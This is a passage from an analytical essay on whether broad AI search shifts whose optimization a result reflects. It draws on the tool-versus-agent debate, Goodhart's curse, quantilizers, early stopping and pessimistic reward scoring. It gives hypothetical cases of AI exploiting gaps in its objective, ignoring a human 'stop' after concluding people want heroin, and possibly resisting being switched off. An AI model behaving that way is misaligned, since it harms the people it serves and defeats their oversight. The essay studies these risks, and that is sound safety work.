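With ten ideas, the two directors nearly always get different results, so whether the reply is empty depends almost entirely on their unstated wishes. With 100,000 ideas, both get the empty message regardless of their wishes. The delegate has the same knowledge, habits and score in every row, so the difference comes from breadth alone.

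The trend doesn't hold at the start of the table. Between one idea and ten, the directors' wishes explain more, because the delegate needs a few tries to come up with an acknowledgement for the second director. Unlike the delegate in the table, a human clerk would also think about the applicants when choosing among ideas, and would reject an empty message that happened to come to mind.

### No number marks the boundary

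No row of the table marks the point where the result stops being the first director's. Her chance of an empty reply passes one half at about 6,900 ideas, but nothing special happens there. One might conclude that breadth can't change whose optimization a result is, since the change would have to happen at some particular point.

This objection is weak as it stands. Children and adults differ even though no single day turns one into the other. Under the argument, a result is the principal's "to the extent that" her wishes explain it, so the argument requires only a gradual decline in how much they explain, not a boundary.

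But the objection points to a more serious problem. The decline depends on roughly the number of ideas multiplied by the share of them that exploit the gap. If one in 100 of the delegate's ideas for the first director were an empty message, her chance of getting one would pass one half at 69 ideas. If the delegate never thought of empty messages, her chance would stay at zero however many ideas the delegate compared. Someone who knows only that an AI compared a million candidates therefore can't tell whether the principal's wishes still mattered.

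### The route-finder

People who use a route-finder don't think the journey has become the software's project, although the software searched far more widely than they could. In 2012 this kind of software was at the centre of an exchange about safety between Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They disagreed about how much a person still contributes when a machine does the searching, which also matters for whose optimization the result reflects.

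The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces part of Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organization where Yudkowsky worked. In it, Karnofsky says that, as he understands it, Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another.

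Karnofsky calls such a program a tool and contrasts it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky thinks that even a very powerful AI could work as a tool. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick its user, because it would not be trying to get any option adopted.

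If the housing search worked as a tool, the director would see a list with the empty reply at the top and the runners-up below it. She could add the missing condition and run the search again. She would make the choice herself, even though the machine had made a million comparisons.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that the calculation itself shapes the answer. A route-finder doesn't check every route. It might use A*, which estimates the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to explore first. A faster variant, weighted A*, guarantees only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest route's length, and which route it returns depends on the details of the algorithm.

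These details matter more on harder problems. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but Yudkowsky notes that nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. For open-ended tasks, he expects at best a good answer that reflects both the objective and the kinds of answer the AI can easily invent.

This supports step 7 more directly than anything else in the exchange, because it identifies a part of the result that comes from the machine rather than from the user's objective. But that part comes from the shortcuts a search takes, not from its breadth, since a search that compared every route would return the quickest one whichever algorithm it used.

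Yudkowsky also doubts that people can check what a tool displays. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Adding a demand for understandable plans to the objective can create new gaps. In an example from the forum discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and learns that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

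He adds that most software doesn't wait for approval anyway. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human advice usually wouldn't be worth getting.

In the comments, Karnofsky used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to make the proposal more precise. A program would compute AIXI's best policy and display it in a fixed way that served no objective. People would ask about the policy's effects, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's objective can refer only to its own sensor data and that nobody can tell what its internal models of the world represent, so its users couldn't give it the purpose they had in mind.

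In the housing office, Karnofsky's proposal would work well, because the director can see within ten seconds that a reply is empty. Yudkowsky's doubts apply to results that the principal can't judge or has no time to judge. A route-finder avoids both problems, however many routes it compares, because its user can state nearly everything she wants and can look over the route before she sets off.

Defenders of step 7 can accept all this, because their argument is about wishes the principal leaves unstated, and a courier who wants only the quickest route has none. But they have to give up the idea that a broader search makes the result the machine's optimization when the stated objective covers everything the principal wants.

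### Hard searches and human organizations

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the difference between a tool and an agent matters much less than Karnofsky supposed. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), by the forum writer Raemon, presents Wentworth's view in a paraphrased and partly fictionalized conversation.

Wentworth's character imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no agent choosing or carrying out any of them. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal, and most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values. Those values are complex, so a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. Most plans don't work at all, and someone who rejected the harmful ones by hand might have to read a great many before reaching a good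 one. People who picture asking an AI for 100 plans tend to assume instead that about half would be reasonable. On this view, the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search," and people are wrong to locate it in the AI that decides or acts.

If Wentworth is right, showing the director a list protects her only when the list contains a good plan and she can recognize it. But his claim also counts against step 7. The harmful plans come from the problem itself, so a team of people who ranked plans only by their chance of success would find the same ones. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that the result reflects the AI's own optimization.

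A commenter on the conversation objected that the argument would have the same form with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" in place of "cure cancer". It clearly fails for chess, since programs win without acquiring any resources, and it probably fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis too. So the form of the argument alone can't show that curing cancer is different. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. A third thought that even chess would be unsafe with an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which might drug the grandmaster. The first commenter replied that it mattered whether *some* AI could do the task safely, not whether every AI would.

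Chess supports the first commenter on breadth. The kinds of candidates a search includes limit what it can find. A chess engine can examine millions of positions without finding a harmful plan, because its candidates are all legal moves.

Human organizations also run wide searches. The 20 people who compared 10,000 suggestions for the housing director chose a phone line, and most people would still call the phone line her project. This suggests that the breadth of a search doesn't change whose optimization the result reflects.

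Defenders of the argument can reply that the team read each suggestion with the applicants in mind, so the director's unstated wishes still explained the choice. This seems right, but it makes the contrast one between delegates who choose by the score alone and delegates who keep the principal's purpose in mind, rather than between people and AI. An AI could in principle be in the second group, and people can be in the first without searching widely. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse mentions that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to their productivity.

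### AI that models the principal's wishes

An AI in the second group might serve unstated wishes better by searching more. Suppose it has read years of the director's letters and scores each procedure by how much it expects her to like it. The letters show that she hates making applicants come to the office twice, though she has never said so. The clerk's three procedures might all require a second visit, while hundreds of the machine's million might not. Scoring this way would also give the two directors in the table different results at 100,000 ideas.

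Arbital's article answers that a wide search will exploit errors in a model of people's wishes just as it exploits errors in any other score. The article distinguishes among what people value, the formal target they give an AI to represent those values, and the AI's current estimate of that target. As the AI learns more, its estimate gets closer to the target, but this does not reduce the gap between the target and what people value.

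In the article's example, developers define human values in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people do and say as evidence about those values, and it heeds a warning that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, by the developers' definition, people want heroin above all. Shouting "stop" no longer has any effect, because the AI already knows everything about brains that the definition makes relevant.

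Leaving the AI uncertain about the objective doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* considers an AI that maximizes expected utility over a range of possible objectives, and concludes that this only replaces the original problem with the problem of specifying the uncertainty correctly.

The heroin example shows that a delegate can become less responsive as it learns more, but not that every model of a person's wishes contains such an error or that a given search would find it. According to Arbital's article, nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Human delegates also have imperfect models of their principals.

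So this objection defeats the general claim that a principal's wishes explain less of the result as the search gets broader. If the score reflects those wishes accurately even for unusual candidates, the wishes explain more of the result. But that accuracy is hard to check, as it is for any other score.

### A gap in the objective

One can also blame the objective rather than the search. The director left the content of the replies out of the objective, and a search of any breadth would have served her if she had included it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives this argument some mathematical support by proving that the harm from optimizing a measure depends critically on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed.

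Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when an incomplete objective does harm, using the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which limited resources force trade-offs. As the optimization approaches the highest possible score, every attribute that the objective leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and

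2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

If the objective includes only happiness, the optimization ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, because their total has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off.

Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the objective is now above its minimum, and people would be worse off than they are now if that attribute fell to its minimum, whatever else improved. The housing office meets this condition if its present replies are somewhat useful and no gain in speed could make up for useless ones. Under Actual Balance, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they were before.

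The word "eventually" matters to this objection because Neth's results are about where the optimization ends, and the same objective may do good for some time before then. In the table, the first director's objective has the same gap in every row, but she is almost certain to avoid the empty reply when the delegate compares ten ideas. The gap is the fault, but the size of the search determines how likely it is to cause harm.

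The director may therefore be to blame for the gap, although the gap decided the outcome because the search was so broad. Who is to blame is a separate question from whose optimization the result reflects.

### What takes the place of the wishes

The argument still holds in a narrower form despite these objections. If the objective omits something the principal wants, some candidates exploit the omission, and candidates are selected by score alone, then a wide enough search can make her unstated wishes irrelevant to the result.

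The further claim in step 7, that the result then reflects the AI's optimization more than the principal's, doesn't follow, because something other than the AI may determine the result in place of her wishes. In the last row of the table, any delegate with a similar stock of ideas would return the empty message if it compared 100,000 of them and chose by punctuality. The director could replace her AI with a competitor's and probably get the same result. When a delegate compares only three ideas, the result depends much more on who the delegate is. Another clerk with a different work history might have hired temporary staff.

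A wide search can thus remove the influence of both the delegate and the principal's unstated wishes. The director's own measure and the fact that an empty message takes no time to write then explain the empty reply.

Yudkowsky's point about search algorithms limits this conclusion. On hard problems, no search comes close to comparing every possible answer, so the result still depends on which answers a particular AI invents easily, and in that way reflects the AI. But if the AI is a trained model, its tendencies come largely from its developer's training, and a narrow search would also reveal them.

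### Limits on the search

If breadth of search is what separates an AI from a human delegate, restricting the search should make human delegation a good precedent again. Researchers have proposed several such restrictions to make AI safer, and these can also serve as tests of the argument.

The simplest restriction is a cap on N, the number of procedures the machine may compare. A machine limited to three compares as many as the clerk does, but it still draws them from its own proposal distribution and has no norms. It may propose empty messages far more often than she does, and if it proposes one, it will choose it.

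A quantilizer limits how far an AI's choice of action can move from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, using the same weights. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top tenth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the idea in *New paper* (2015), which summarizes work by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

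The quantilizer puts all its probability on a share q of the base distribution, so each action in that share becomes 1/q times as likely as before. No action can gain more than that. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of sampling actions from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, even if nobody knows what the cost is. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor explains that the method treats the stated objective as an estimate that is accurate on average over the base distribution but could be badly wrong about any rare action. It therefore never puts all its probability on one rare action with a high score.

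The 1/q bound is the N-fold bound with 1/q in place of N, so a 0.1-quantilizer and a cap of ten candidates allow the same worst case. Their performance differs slightly. Suppose again that scores follow a standard normal distribution. The next table gives the expected true value of the chosen candidate with an accurate score, and with the earlier example of a score that overstates the value by 10 whenever it is above 4:

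| Method | Largest possible increase in the chance of a bad outcome | Value with an accurate score | Value with a score that fails above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 | 3 times | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 times | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 times | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 4.86 | −5.1 |

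The quantilizer does better than the cap in each pair, which fits Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal among methods with the same limit on harm. A 0.01-quantilizer gets just over half the value of the best of a million when the score is accurate, but it avoids the loss when the score fails.

A quantilizer may examine a million candidates to find the top tenth. Suppose it does this for each of the two directors, using the clerk's ideas for that director's office as its base distribution. The director who wants answers gets an empty message 0.1 percent of the time, and the other director gets one every time. The directors' wishes still explain the results, because they shape the base distribution, and selecting by score can make an idea at most ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. The number of candidates compared therefore matters less than how much the score can change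 the choice from what a person would have suggested.

This works only if the base distribution is like a person's. If 1 percent of it were empty messages, a 0.1-quantilizer could choose one up to 10 percent of the time. MIRI acknowledges this dependence and adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors can multiply across decisions, as they do over the rounds of an evolutionary search. A fast AI would soon make so many decisions that the bound would offer little protection.

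A quantilizer limits how often it takes rare actions, including good ones. If AlphaGo's estimate of how rarely a human would play Move 37 is right, a 0.1-quantilizer based on human play would choose it at most once in 1,000 games that reached the same position.

A quantilizer also lacks the second stage of human choice that Morris and colleagues described, in which people pick whichever of their few ideas suits the occasion. With a human base distribution, it copies the first stage, in which those ideas come to mind, but it then ranks the options by the stated objective and picks at random from the top.

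Early stopping limits how long an optimization runs. Neth discusses a version called "chill optimization", in which people optimize the best measure they have until they notice things getting worse, then stop, look for a better measure and start again. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose people start with 3 of each. Happiness can rise to about 3.58 before beauty has to fall, which brings the total to its peak of 6.58. People who stopped there would be very close to the best possible total, 6.64. If they kept going, the total would fall back to 6 when happiness reached 4, and would end at 4.25.

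To stop the optimization early, people don't need to know the exact value of anything, but they do have to notice whether life is getting better or worse. Neth warns that things might get worse from the very beginning, and that an AI might resist being switched off. People who stop early can also miss an improvement that would have followed a temporary decline. Early stopping restores the power to step in that the director has over a clerk, provided the optimization is slow enough for her to use it, but it doesn't tell the delegate why she stopped it.

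Pessimistic scoring leaves N alone and changes the score. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how their reward model internally represented a language model's typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they used the size of its error as a penalty:

adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried choosing by the penalty alone, which means taking the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model's opinion of its quality. With 512 candidates, the accuracy was:

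| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Every result in the table uses the same number of candidates, so a wide search can recover much of its lost accuracy without comparing fewer answers. On the two harder sets, the reward model was such a poor guide that ignoring its score worked best. The small network was trained only on school mathematics problems, which makes its success on the other two sets more impressive.

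The penalty does part of what norms and conventional wisdom do for a clerk, because it counts against strange options even if they score well, though it may also count against brilliant ones. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method as too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty is more selective, but it still measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether anyone would want it. If a language model often wrote empty acknowledgements, they would count as familiar and would not be penalized, even though the director wanted her applicants to get answers.
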